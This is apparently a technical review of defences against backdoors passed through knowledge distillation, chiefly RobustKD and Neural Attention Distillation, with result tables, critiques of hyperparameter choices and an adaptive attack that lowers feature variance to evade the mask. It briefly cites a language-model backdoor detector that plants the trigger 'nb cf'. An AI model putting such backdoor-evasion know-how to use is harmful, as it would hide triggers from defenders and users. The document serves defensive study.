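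*Overhaul distillation*, the code that Heo and colleagues released, weights the distances at the three matched layers by 1/4, 1/2 and 1, from first to last. It divides the weighted sum by 1,000 and adds the result to the cross-entropy of the student's predictions. RobustKD would replace F with F′ in this scheme.

Because the features come from before the ReLU, the variance finding may also have a more ordinary explanation. Where a batch normalisation layer comes directly before the ReLU, that layer's learned standard deviations and means largely determine how much the features vary on ordinary images. A backdoored network with 30% more variance may simply have learned larger values for these parameters. An attack that changes the training objective, as CKD and the latent backdoor attack do, could cause this even if the extra variance doesn't contain the backdoor.

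### What an additive mask can remove

Lowering the variance of a feature map doesn't necessarily remove information. Halving every activation in the example cuts the variance from 1.34 to about 0.34, but every pattern in the map is still there, at half strength. The student could match the halved map without learning anything different, because the extra layer between the student's features and the teacher's can do the halving. In the code of Heo and colleagues, this layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalisation, which can scale and shift each channel.

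A mask that only adds something has a further limitation. Its starting value is an average over many images, which suggests that RobustKD uses one mask for all of them. In that case, the mask cancels out when one compares an image x with the same image carrying the trigger δ:

F′(x + δ) − F′(x) = F(x + δ) − F(x)

If a channel has an activation of 0.5 on the clean image and 3.0 on the triggered one, adding a mask value of −1 changes these to −0.5 and 2.0, so the difference is still 2.5.

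Concept erasure tries to remove one kind of information from a network's features and leave the rest alone. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if no linear classifier can tell two groups of inputs apart better than a constant guess, the groups must have the same average features. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also states the converse, so equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to prevent a linear classifier from telling the groups apart. A shared mask moves the averages of the clean and triggered groups by the same amount. If the averages differed before, they still differ, and a linear classifier can still pick out the triggered images.

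The correction used in *LEACE* depends on the input:

F′ = F − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (F − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the features and Σ is their covariance matrix. The factor Σ^{+1/2} rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction that separates the two groups, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling. The correction is zero for an input at the average and grows with the input's distance from it along the separating direction. RobustKD's user could not apply this formula, because finding the direction requires examples known to carry the trigger. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even when the two groups have equal averages, a linear score may still tend to rank one group above the other.

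*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) closes the gap in another way. Based on the observation that a trigger shifts the activations of different images in a similar direction, the method transforms the activations of triggered images until their distribution matches that of clean ones. This works because the correction applies only to the triggered images; shifting the clean images by the same amount would leave the gap in place.

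None of this proves that RobustKD fails, because the user doesn't need the masked teacher as a classifier and keeps only the student, which learned from clean images. The mask can work without removing the trigger's effect from the teacher, as long as it changes what the student learns from those images.

One way it could do this is through the margin ReLU. Suppose a channel responds to yellow, with an activation of 0.6 on a faded warning sign and 3.0 on the attacker's yellow square. A mask value of −1 lowers the response to the warning sign to −0.4. If the margin is −0.3, the margin ReLU clips this to −0.3, so the student's target amounts to no response. Matching the targets then depends less on detecting yellow, so the student may respond less to the yellow square too. The extra layer cannot undo this, because the clipping removes the differences between the weaker responses.

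The variance loss does not aim at such channels, though. Write each clean feature map as the average map plus what is particular to that image: F(x) = F̄ + R(x). If the variance covers the whole map, its average over the clean images is

Var(F̄ + mp) + average of Var(R(x))

The mask affects only the first term. That term is zero when the mask subtracts the average map and adds the same constant everywhere. For this, with m = 0.2, p must move from its initial value, F̄, to −5F̄ plus a constant. The second term contains everything that distinguishes one clean image from another.

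Such a mask lowers the activations that are highest on average over the clean images and raises the lowest. Suppose the constant is 1. A yellow channel that averages 2.0 would fall by 1.0, which could erase its weak responses but not its strong ones. A channel reserved for the trigger might average 0.1 on clean images, and the mask would raise it by 0.9. The variance loss therefore most strongly suppresses the features that are most active on clean images, whether or not the backdoor uses them. The cross-entropy loss can counteract this to preserve accuracy, but it is also computed without any information about the trigger.

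By this reasoning, the variance loss should remove only some backdoors, and those only partly, so RobustKD's reported ASR of below 5% on the WRN 16-2 student is surprising. The mask may help for another reason. It can vary by position, while the extra layer can only shift a whole channel, so the student may be unable to match the masked map closely. The student's features might then depend less on the teacher and more on the labels. Chen and colleagues found that a mask trained with cross-entropy alone defended well, which fits this explanation better than the variance hypothesis.

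Alternatively, the released method may use a different mask for each image, despite the shared starting value. Such a mask could flatten each map separately and remove a direction as *LEACE* does, but without triggered examples, it would remove the right direction only by luck or through its effect on clean images. Distilling through a random mask of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. If the student's ASR fell just as far, the variance loss could not be the cause.

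## RobustKD: results and the choice of mask coefficient

The equations suggest that RobustKD's variance loss should only partly weaken a backdoor, but RobustKD removed most of both backdoors that Chen and colleagues tested it on. Their other experiments help explain why, and suggest that the variance loss contributes less to the removal than its designers claim.

### The main comparison

Chen and colleagues used the CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Flower-17 and ImageNet data sets. They poisoned teachers with CKD or the latent backdoor attack, then trained students from them both with ordinary feature distillation, which RobustKD builds on, and with RobustKD. Comparing the two kinds of student should show the mask's effect. The main runs used m = 0.2.

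In the table, the number before each arrow is the student's ASR in per cent after ordinary distillation, and the number after it is the ASR with RobustKD. The last column shows how much RobustKD lowered clean accuracy, in percentage points, first for CKD and then for the latent backdoor attack.

| Data set | Teacher → student | CKD | Latent backdoor | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN 28-4 → WRN 16-2 | 90.17 → 4.32 | 80.46 → 2.67 | 3.66 / 2.37 |
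| CIFAR-100 | WRN 28-4 → ResNet 56 | 93.58 → 3.31 | 72.84 → 0.72 | 4.05 / 3.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 95.68 → 10.54 | 76.42 → 5.69 | 2.05 / 3.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 92.38 → 8.46 | 77.83 → 7.15 | 1.79 / 2.01 |
| GTSRB | WRN 28-4 → WRN 16-2 | 92.63 → 6.45 | 74.12 → 8.14 | 1.26 / 2.05 |
| GTSRB | WRN 28-4 → ResNet 56 | 93.54 → 4.01 | 75.49 → 3.87 | 2.18 / 1.94 |
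| GTSRB | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 94.87 → 6.73 | 70.58 → 5.69 | 2.49 / 0.74 |
| GTSRB | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 95.52 → 8.32 | 78.46 → 2.51 | 1.96 / 1.58 |
| Flower-17 | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 75.81 → 6.42 | 70.42 → 4.13 | 3.71 / 3.48 |
| Flower-17 | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 82.36 → 8.12 | 80.17 → 2.56 | 6.05 / 3.30 |
| ImageNet | Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 53.34 → 6.93 | 49.04 → 7.24 | 2.62 / 0.88 |
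| ImageNet | Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 55.36 → 8.41 | 50.14 → 5.64 | 2.00 / 0.92 |
| Average | | 84.6 → 6.8 | 71.3 → 4.7 | 2.8 / 2.2 |

RobustKD has a large effect in every row and brings the ASR below 10% in 23 of the 24 results, though Chen and colleagues write that it does so in all cases. The exception is the WRN 28-4 student on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of 10.54% against CKD.

The headline result is an average reduction in ASR of 85%. This probably compares RobustKD's students with their teachers, because average ASR is 85 percentage points lower in the students (5.8%) than in the teachers (91.0%). Compared with ordinary distillation, the average reduction is 72 points, or 93%. Comparing students with teachers credits RobustKD with whatever ordinary distillation would have removed anyway, which is 13 points on average and about 33 points on ImageNet.

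The remaining ASR is hard to interpret. A CIFAR-100 student with 75% accuracy would choose the target class for only about 0.25% of images if its errors were spread evenly, so an ASR of 4% or 10% is more than ordinary error. Some of the backdoor may have survived, or the trigger may also work slightly on students of clean teachers. When Wang and Zhao tested such students for their own attack on distillation, they measured an ASR between 3.4% and 11.9%, depending on the teacher's architecture. By that standard, some of RobustKD's students may have no backdoor left.

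The low ASR of the students trained with RobustKD shows that these triggers need a backdoor to work well. If the triggers worked well on any network, the ASR would have been high for these students too.

### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by about 4% in one place and 3% in another. The averages in the table are a little lower. The largest loss is 6.05 points, for the Pyramid-110 student on Flower-17 with a CKD teacher. Flower-17 has only 170 test images, so that loss amounts to about ten images. The losses of around 4 points on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test images, are better evidence that RobustKD reduces clean accuracy.

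The GTSRB baselines look doubtful. Six of the eight students trained with ordinary distillation have an accuracy of exactly 100.00% on 12,630 test images, although their teachers, at 98.57% and 99.27%, would misclassify roughly 90 to 180 of them. Chen and colleagues also report a second set of results for ordinary distillation, with accuracies of 97.1% to 98.4% for the same GTSRB pairs. Using that set as the baseline throughout reduces the average accuracy loss from RobustKD to 1.4 points for CKD and 1.0 for the latent backdoor attack. They don't report the number of runs or a measure of spread for either set, so the average loss is somewhere between one and three points.

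### How Chen and colleagues chose m

Chen and colleagues varied the mask coefficient m while distilling a WRN 28-4 into a WRN 16-4 on CIFAR-100. The defence worked best at m = 0.1 and weakened somewhat as m grew, but it was still fairly stable at 0.6 and always removed at least 70% of the backdoor. They conclude that RobustKD is not sensitive to its parameters and that a smaller m helps.

Lowering m must eventually stop helping, because m = 0 switches the mask off and leaves ordinary feature distillation, which gave this pair an ASR of 96.13% against CKD. The defence must therefore go from useless to its best somewhere between 0 and 0.1. This range matters most for choosing m, and testing it would also help show how the mask works. If training barely changes p, a mask of a tenth of the average feature map is enough to remove most of a backdoor, which would be surprising. But training may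 be able to make p large, in which case the defence could keep working at very small m.

The advice on m is also inconsistent. In discussing their method's limits, Chen and colleagues write that it works better with larger values of m and more masked layers. Their own test supports the claim about layers but contradicts the one about m.

The main runs used m = 0.2, which was not the best value in the sensitivity test, so the researchers do not seem to have chosen it to flatter their results. The same value worked for two attacks and four data sets. It may carry over well because p starts as the average feature map, so m = 0.2 initially adds a fifth of that average whether a teacher's activations are large or small. A defender with no better information could use 0.2.

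The published procedure is to choose the value of m with the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR, which a defender can't do without the trigger. A defender who had the trigger could use the trigger directly, for example by adding it to clean images, keeping their correct labels, and training the student on them.

This problem is common in backdoor defence. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had set most defences' hyperparameters (the settings that training does not learn) by experiment, with no clear strategy for choosing them when the attack is unknown. For their own comparison, Abad and colleagues used the default values in the official code. The choice can matter a great deal. When Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the distillation loss in Neural Attention Distillation, a high weight badly damaged clean accuracy, while a low one did not reduce the ASR of an attack that blends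 a pattern into the image.

### Choosing m without the trigger

A defender can always measure clean accuracy on trusted images kept out of training. With many defences, they can therefore increase the suppression until accuracy has fallen by as much as the user can tolerate. This rule does not suit m, because a larger m weakens RobustKD's defence. It would suit a weight on the variance loss, because Chen and colleagues found that training the mask on that loss alone removes more of the backdoor and lowers accuracy more, but RobustKD has no such weight. Even with one, the defender would know only how much they had damaged the ordinary task, and would have to hope that the backdoor was damaged more.

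One could also measure the variance of the masked features on clean images, but the worse results of the rule F′ = (1 − m)F + p × m suggest that this variance is a poor guide to the backdoor.

A better option is to plant a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. *Pick your Poison* (2023) tunes defences for image classifiers this way. It fine-tunes the suspect network on trusted data with an added BadNets trigger, then looks for the settings that work best against this backdoor. The network's weights and a clean subset are enough for a defender to do this.

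*CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a fuller version to tune a backdoor detector for language models. It makes several copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes some on random parts of the clean data, and plants a backdoor in the others, with a random target class and the meaningless trigger "nb cf". It then chooses the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean copies. If the original model already had a backdoor, the poisoned copies have two, but only the planted one is used to choose the setting.

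For RobustKD, the procedure could look like this:

1. Copy the suspect teacher several times. Plant a known backdoor in some copies and fine-tune the others on clean images only.
2. Distil a student from each copy with ordinary feature distillation, to check that the planted backdoor passes to the student at all.
3. Distil new students with RobustKD at several values of m, including some below 0.1.
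4. Measure clean accuracy and the ASR of the known trigger in every student. The students of the copies without a planted backdoor show how often the trigger works by itself.
5. Use the best value of m to distil the original teacher.

The defender has to plant a backdoor that survives ordinary distillation, and check that it does. If the backdoor vanishes at that stage, as those with artificial triggers did for Lee and colleagues, every value of m will look equally good. Wang and Zhao found that two versions of a backdoor can both work almost perfectly in the teacher but have ASRs of about 4% and 97% in the student, depending on how the attacker fine-tuned the teacher.

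The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Testing five values of m on three planted backdoors requires 15 runs of RobustKD, each with 300 rounds of distillation, before the final run. The clean subset has to provide the data for planting, distilling and testing, so a small one may not be enough.

Even when done carefully, tuning m on a planted backdoor assumes that the unknown backdoor behaves like the planted one. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) raises a related objection to competitions that give entrants known poisoned models, made with attacks the same as or similar to those in the final test. It argues that tuning a defence on such models makes the defence supervised, while a realistic defender knows almost nothing about the attack. Planting one's own backdoor avoids the need for someone else's poisoned models, but the settings may still fit only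 one type of attack. Varying the planted trigger (using a patch, a blend and a warp, for example) would at least show whether the best m changes with it.

### Which parts of the method do the work

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of RobustKD by leaving some of them out, using CIFAR-100 and teachers poisoned by CKD and the latent backdoor attack.

One test varied which layers receive a mask. With a mask on only the last matched layer, the defence mostly failed: the WRN 16-4 student kept at least about 69% of the backdoor, and even the best student kept about 20%. Masking the last two layers helped, but the WRN 16-4 student still kept at least 40% of the CKD backdoor. Masking all the matched layers, as the standard version of RobustKD does, worked best.

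They explain that with more layers, the student acquires more of the teacher's knowledge. That might account for the better accuracy, but a student that learns more from a poisoned teacher should not end up with less of its backdoor. More likely, each layer without a mask exposes the student to the teacher's original features, from which it can learn the backdoor.

Much of the benefit therefore depends on the masks in earlier layers, the ones whose training the published equations leave unclear.

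Another test compared different losses for training the mask. With cross-entropy alone, the mask defended well, and the best student kept only 2% of the backdoor. With variance loss alone, the mask removed more of the backdoor, but clean accuracy usually fell by about 6%, and by 8% in the worst case. With both losses, clean accuracy was about the same as with cross-entropy alone, or slightly better, but the mask removed less of the backdoor than with variance loss alone.

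Chen and colleagues attribute the success of RobustKD to lower feature variance. The test of the losses makes this doubtful, because cross-entropy alone removed most of the backdoor, although it has no term that lowers variance. At most, the variance loss improves a mask that already works. Measuring the improvement would require comparing the ASR with both losses to the ASR with cross-entropy alone, for each student and over several runs. In their discussion, they compare those two settings only on accuracy.

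The strong backdoor removal by variance loss alone is weaker evidence than it appears, because the mask also lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points, which means it damages useful features too. A student that learns less from its teacher overall will probably also learn less of the backdoor.

Wang and Zhao distilled a poisoned CIFAR-10 teacher through its outputs, without a mask, and varied how much of the student's loss came from the teacher rather than the true labels. Reducing the teacher's share from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the student's ASR from 97.4% to 18.5% and slightly raised clean accuracy, from 89.8% to 90.1%. RobustKD may partly work the same way, if its mask makes the student rely more on the labels. A useful control would be ordinary feature distillation with a smaller weight on the feature distance. If this lowered the ASR as much as RobustKD does for the same loss of accuracy, the mask would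 be unnecessary.

### Larger students and an adaptive attack

RobustKD did worst against CKD when the student was a WRN 16-4, which has the same width as the WRN 28-4 teacher, or a WRN 28-2, which has the same depth. Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack by adding to CKD a loss that lowers the teacher's feature variance. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 for all four students of this teacher. All figures except the parameter counts are ASR in per cent.

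| Student | Parameters | CKD, ordinary distillation | CKD, RobustKD | Latent backdoor, RobustKD | Adaptive CKD, RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN 16-2 | 0.70 million | 90.17 | 4.32 | 2.67 | 14.42 |
| ResNet 56 | 0.86 million | 93.58 | 3.31 | 0.72 | 12.86 |
| WRN 28-2 | 1.47 million | 94.05 | 10.94 | 3.56 | 19.43 |
| WRN 16-4 | 2.77 million | 96.13 | 13.32 | 1.61 | 16.14 |

Chen and colleagues say the WRN 16-4 and WRN 28-2 had a higher ASR because they are similar to the teacher and so learn from it more easily. Their size may explain it just as well. The two students with fewer than a million parameters had an ASR of 3% to 4%, and the two larger ones 11% to 13%. On CIFAR-100, the Pyramid-200 teacher's students had an ASR of 8.46% with 3.91 million parameters and 10.54% with 5.87 million. A larger student can probably match the masked features more closely, and so recover more of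 what the mask failed to remove. The pattern is weaker for the latent backdoor attack, where the WRN 16-4 did better than the much smaller WRN 16-2.

If size is the cause, RobustKD is safest when it compresses the model severely, and a company that only halves its model's size can expect more of the backdoor to remain.

The adaptive attack raised the ASR for every student, and more than tripled it for the two smallest. Chen and colleagues conclude that RobustKD still removes 75% of the backdoor, which also matches the gap between the teacher's ASR (90.56%) and the students' average (15.7%). They did not report an ASR for the adaptive attack after ordinary distillation. If the variance penalty itself made the backdoor less likely to pass to students, part of that gap would be due to the attack's weakness rather than to RobustKD.

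The adaptive attack also leaves the attacker with a less accurate teacher. The teacher's clean accuracy was 75.47%, compared with about 78% to 79% for the poisoned teachers in the other CIFAR-100 tests.

It is unknown how far the penalty in the adaptive test lowered the teacher's variance, so the test's bearing on the variance hypothesis is unclear. If the variance fell to the level of a clean network, RobustKD removed most of a backdoor that had no excess variance, and its success must come from something else. If the variance hardly fell, the attack did not really test the hypothesis. In either case, the attacker adapted only to the idea behind RobustKD, so a more demanding test would let the attacker train the teacher against the whole defence, including the masks and the distillation.

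### Attacks and defences left out

Both attacks in the main comparison belong to a small class that survives feature distillation, and one of them, CKD, comes from the same group as RobustKD. *CheatKD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CKD, reported an average ASR of 85.7% over four data sets and six pairs of models, close to the 84.6% for ordinary distillation in the RobustKD experiments. The two baseline figures are consistent, but both come from the same group.

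Chen and colleagues did not test RobustKD against the hidden trigger attack or BadNets, although they measured the feature variance of a BadNets network. The hidden trigger attack had an ASR of more than 20% in the CIFAR-100 students, higher than any ASR that remained after RobustKD in the main comparison, so there was still something to remove. They also did not vary the strength of the attacks, although Abad and colleagues found that even modest poisoning made many defences much less effective on CIFAR-100.

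RobustKD is also limited to feature distillation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its success does not extend to distillation from outputs or from relations between examples. They suggest adding the matching losses for those methods, but do not test this. Their abstract mentions four baselines and networks such as ResNet50 and MobileNet, but the results include neither network and only one baseline, ordinary feature distillation. Ordinary distillation is not a defence, so comparing RobustKD only with it also undercuts the claim of a 75% improvement over the state of the art.

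RobustKD's code is public, but no one appears to have independently replicated its results or included it in a later comparison. Chen and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024 and had not revised it by September 2025.

The most important missing comparison is with repairing the teacher before distilling it. Chen and colleagues considered this approach but decided against it, because existing backdoor removal methods do not guarantee that the student will still perform well. Wang and Zhao later tried it on CIFAR-10 against their own attack. They repaired three poisoned teachers with Neural Attention Distillation, then distilled each one using its outputs.

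| Teacher | Student ASR, no repair | Student ASR, repaired teacher | Student ASR, clean teacher | Student accuracy, no repair → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 97.51 | 3.34 | 3.73 | 89.79 → 85.73 |
| VGG-16 | 99.30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 88.90 → 86.28 |
| RegNet-Y | 96.63 | 9.80 | 11.92 | 89.28 → 83.86 |

After the repair, the trigger worked no better on the students than on students of clean teachers. For RegNet-Y, the ASR was 9.80%, which was lower than the clean student's. The students lost between 2.6 and 5.4 points of accuracy, somewhat more than RobustKD's average. The repaired teachers were much less accurate, at only 63% to 77%, and the students recovered most of the loss, presumably because they also learned from the true labels.

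These numbers do not show which approach is better, because the attacks, the data and the kind of distillation all differ. Wang and Zhao also describe their backdoor as fragile, since it depends on small shifts in the teacher's outputs that fine-tuning easily erases. CKD might survive the same repair, but Wang and Zhao's results still weaken the argument that compression needs its own defence. Running both methods on the same CKD teachers would be a simple way to test that argument.

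## Neural Attention Distillation

Wang and Zhao repaired their poisoned teachers with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a 2021 method by Li and colleagues. NAD has no mask, and it compares the teacher's and student's attention maps instead of their full feature maps.

### The procedure

1. The defender copies the poisoned network and fine-tunes the copy on the clean subset.
2. The defender freezes the copy, which becomes the teacher.
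3. The original network, with its backdoor intact, becomes the student. Both networks receive the same clean images, and the defender computes an attention map after each of the three groups of layers.
4. The student trains to classify the images correctly and to match the teacher's maps. Ten passes through the 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64 come to about 400 training steps.
5. The defender keeps the student and discards the teacher.

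Fine-tuning, the first step of NAD, leaves much of the backdoor in place. Continuing past this step is worthwhile only if the student ends up with less of the backdoor than the fine-tuned teacher, which would be surprising because the student is trained to copy that teacher.

### Attention maps and the loss

Li and colleagues take three attention operators from earlier work on distillation:

A_sum(F) = Σ_i |F_i|

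A_sum^p(F) = Σ_i |F_i|^p

A_mean^p(F) = (1/C) Σ_i |F_i|^p

Here F_i holds the activations of channel i, C is the number of channels and p is greater than 1. In the small WRN 16-1 that they repair, the last group of layers produces a 64 × 8 × 8 feature map, which the sum over channels reduces to an 8 × 8 attention map. Their main experiments sum the squared activations (p = 2).

The distance at one layer is

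d = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

where F_T and F_S are the teacher's and student's feature maps and ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Dividing each map by its length removes its overall scale, so doubling every activation in the student changes nothing. The total loss adds the distances at the three layers to the cross-entropy:

L = L_CE + β Σ_l d_l

The weight β sets how much the attention maps matter. At β = 0, NAD is plain fine-tuning.

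For example, a layer might have two channels and two positions, with student channels (1, 1) and (0, 3) and teacher channels (1, 1) and (0, 1). Squaring the activations and adding them across channels gives an attention map of (1 + 0, 1 + 9) = (1, 10) for the student and (1, 2) for the teacher. Dividing each map by its length (√101 and √5) gives (0.10, 1.00) and (0.45, 0.89), which are about 0.36 apart. Without squaring, the maps would be (1, 4) and (1, 2), and their distance after the same division would be about 0.22. A higher power gives more weight to the strongest activations, which is the closest NAD comes to using a mask.

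The student can reduce the distance to zero by lowering its 3 to 1. It can also keep the 3 and raise the first channel's response at the first position from 1 to about 2.24, because the map then becomes (5, 10), which has the same proportions as (1, 2). So the loss does not force the student to suppress a strong response.

Li and colleagues argue that the power p widens the gap between backdoor neurons and ordinary ones. This is true on triggered images, but training uses only clean images, on which backdoor neurons are mostly inactive and ordinary features produce the strongest activations. With the squared map, the attention loss gives no gradient to an activation of zero, because the derivative of F² is 2F. This contradicts their claim that attention maps send a training signal to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. In the example, the student's 3 receives three times the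 gradient of the 1 at the same position, and the 0 receives none. NAD must therefore affect a dormant backdoor indirectly, by changing earlier weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary features.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested NAD on six attacks. The Trojan attack computes its trigger from the network, the sinusoidal attack adds faint stripes, and the reflection attack imitates a reflection in glass. The reflection experiment used GTSRB, and the other five used CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

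| Attack | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | Clean accuracy, before → NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 4.77 | 85.65 → 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 19.63 | 81.24 → 79.16 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 4.04 | 84.95 → 81.68 |
| Clean-label | 99.21 | 75.08 | 9.18 | 82.43 → 80.34 |
| Sinusoidal | 99.91 | 9.18 | 2.52 | 84.36 → 81.95 |
| Reflection | 95.16 | 14.38 | 3.18 | 82.38 → 80.73 |
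| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 7.22 | 83.50 → 80.83 |

This was a large improvement in 2021. Fine-pruning, which removes channels that clean images barely activate and then fine-tunes the network, left an average ASR of 67.00%. Mode connectivity repair, which looks for a better network on a path between two copies of the poisoned one, left 25.59%, though it beat NAD by less than a percentage point on both BadNets and the sinusoidal attack. Every ASR in the table was measured with the attacker's own trigger, so a different trigger might still activate the backdoor.

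The student's ASR is below the fine-tuned network's in every row. It is highest for the Trojan and clean-label attacks, where fine-tuning also removed the least, so the student seems to inherit part of the backdoor when its teacher is poorly cleaned.

For two of the attacks, Li and colleagues also retrained the network on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. This worked slightly better than NAD on BadNets, with an ASR of 3.91%, but left an ASR of 25.23% on the clean-label attack. Even a defender who knows the trigger may therefore do better with NAD, at least against triggers with complex noise.

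The NAD paper tests one adaptive attack, which moves the BadNets square to the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are. Against the strongest version of this attack, the ASR was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD. This was a mild test, because the attacker only chose the square's position and did not train the network to keep its attention maps unchanged.

### Clean data, operator and teacher

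With 1% of the training data, or 500 images, NAD reduced the average ASR only to 35.93% and lowered accuracy by 4.69 points. With 20%, NAD brought the ASR close to zero, while fine-tuning was still about ten points worse.

Li and colleagues compared four attention operators on BadNets. After five passes the ASR was 12.28% for the plain mean, 6.89% for the plain sum, 4.60% for the squared mean and 4.21% for the squared sum, and they chose the last. But the mean is the sum divided by C, and the normalisation cancels that factor, so the two give the same loss. The gap of more than five points between the plain mean and the plain sum must therefore come from chance or from some detail of the code. Squaring lowered the ASR in both pairs, by 7.7 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps, but it is hard to tell how much when equivalent operators can differ by five points.

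In the same test, one pass with the squared sum cut the ASR from 100% to 1.36% and clean accuracy from 85.86% to 47.25%. Two passes later, accuracy had recovered to 81.12% and the ASR had risen to 5.12%. With the plain sum, the first pass reduced both by less, to 68.81% accuracy and 9.38% ASR. NAD seems to first erase much of what the network has learned, including much of the backdoor, and then reteach it only the ordinary task, because the clean images contain nothing that would teach it the backdoor. This would explain how the student can end up cleaner than its teacher.

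Tests of different teachers fit this account. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles, with the poisoned network as the teacher and the fine-tuned copy as the student, the ASR fell only slightly, but almost any other teacher worked. They trained five networks of different widths and depths from scratch on the clean subset. These could serve as teachers without an extra layer to match sizes because attention maps have no channels. They were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 61% to 65%, yet they cut the ASR of BadNets to between 2.95% and 4.68%. The students' accuracy suffered more, ending between 74.5% and 79.1%. Against the Trojan attack, teachers trained from scratch did better than fine-tuned ones, presumably because they had no backdoor to pass on. The main advantage of a fine-tuned teacher is that it preserves accuracy. With 20% clean data, a teacher trained from scratch lowered the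 ASR by 0.15 points more than a fine-tuned one but also reduced accuracy by another 2.5 points.

Over 20 passes, the student became more like its partly cleaned teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off, at around the fifth pass. Applying NAD several times in a row raised the attack success rate by about two points in some cases.

With ordinary feature distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's raw activations instead of its attention maps, the ASR of BadNets stayed at 98.44%, against 3.81% with attention maps in the same test. Li and colleagues reason that the trigger's effect is scattered over many channels and that the attention map gathers it in one place. That does not explain why raw activations did so much worse than fine-tuning alone, which left an ASR of 17.18%. The raw-feature loss must have preserved the backdoor.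 A poisoned network and its fine-tuned copy probably have very similar feature maps on clean images, so a loss on every activation keeps the student close to its starting state, including the backdoor. Matching attention maps leaves the student freer to rearrange its channels. RobustKD can match raw features without this problem because its student is a new network.

### Tuning β and the learning rate

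Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack. Their summary of the attack configurations omits the β values. For the adaptive attack, they used 10,000 or 20,000, and at 50,000 the network lost more than half of its accuracy.

Such large values of β are puzzling given the published formula. Attention maps contain no negative entries, so the distance between two normalised maps is at most √2. With β = 1,000, a distance of 0.36 would add 360 to the loss, while the cross-entropy of a ten-class network that guesses at random is about 2.3. Values in the thousands make sense if the code averages the squared differences over all positions. The same distance would then add about 2.0 for an 8 × 8 map, and a sixteenth of that for the 32 × 32 map from the first group of layers. A good value of β would therefore depend on the size of the maps,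 so a defender could not carry it over from one network or implementation to another. The version of the method in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorBench's *defense.nad*, has a separate β for each of the three layers and also leaves p as a setting.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) both use NAD as a baseline and report the results of a search over β. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, on CIFAR-10. WaNet is an attack that uses a slight warp as its trigger.

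| β | BadNets, Huang and colleagues | WaNet, Huang and colleagues | BadNets, Gao and colleagues | WaNet, Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92.96 / 27.74 | 92.43 / 18.48 | 90.6 / 12.9 | 89.2 / 21.8 |
| 1,500 | 90.47 / 1.20 | 88.08 / 3.58 | 88.2 / 4.6 | 83.1 / 13.1 |
| 5,000 | 19.91 / 0.40 | 26.63 / 0.32 | 32.2 / 2.7 | 40.2 / 6.3 |

Accuracy and ASR fall together, and somewhere between 1,500 and 5,000 the network stops being useful.

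Both groups used the ASR to choose β. Huang and colleagues took the value with the largest difference between clean accuracy and ASR. For WaNet, Gao and colleagues used a β of 2,000, which gave an accuracy of 71.3% and an ASR of 6.7%, although a β of 1,000 gave 87.5% and 11.8%. By the rule of Huang and colleagues, 1,000 is clearly the better setting. The main comparison by Gao and colleagues includes only the result for 2,000, which makes NAD appear to reduce accuracy far more than it has to.

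For a defender without the trigger, Li and colleagues recommend raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. The rule relies on their claim that a larger β always removes more of the backdoor. This is roughly true on CIFAR-10, but the rule can fail on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. There, a β of 500 was enough against BadNets, with 97.1% accuracy and an ASR of 0.2%. Against a blended trigger, a β of 2,500 left accuracy at 96.2% and the ASR at 99.1%. At 5,000 the figures were 93.3% and 62.4%, and at 7,500 they were 55.7% and 1.2%. None of the values that Gao and colleagues tried removed this backdoor while keeping the network usable, and a defender could not have detected the failure from clean accuracy.

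The useful range of β also varies widely between data sets. Huang and colleagues searched from 5,000 to 10,000 on ImageNet but from 10 to 70 on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. Gao and colleagues started at 500 on VGGFace2, and no setting gave an accuracy above 56.1%, so their range was probably far too high. ASR also does not change smoothly with β. For BadNets on VGGFace2, Huang and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.18% at a β of 40 and 14.52% at 50.

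The learning rate of the fine-tuning step matters just as much, because it determines how good the teacher is. Huang and colleagues tried three starting rates on CIFAR-10 with BadNets. At 0.1, the rate in the original paper, the teacher's accuracy fell to 32.64%. At 0.001, accuracy was 94.91%, but the ASR was still 100%, so the teacher was no cleaner than the student. They settled on 0.01, which gave an accuracy of 90.70% and an ASR of 15.66%.

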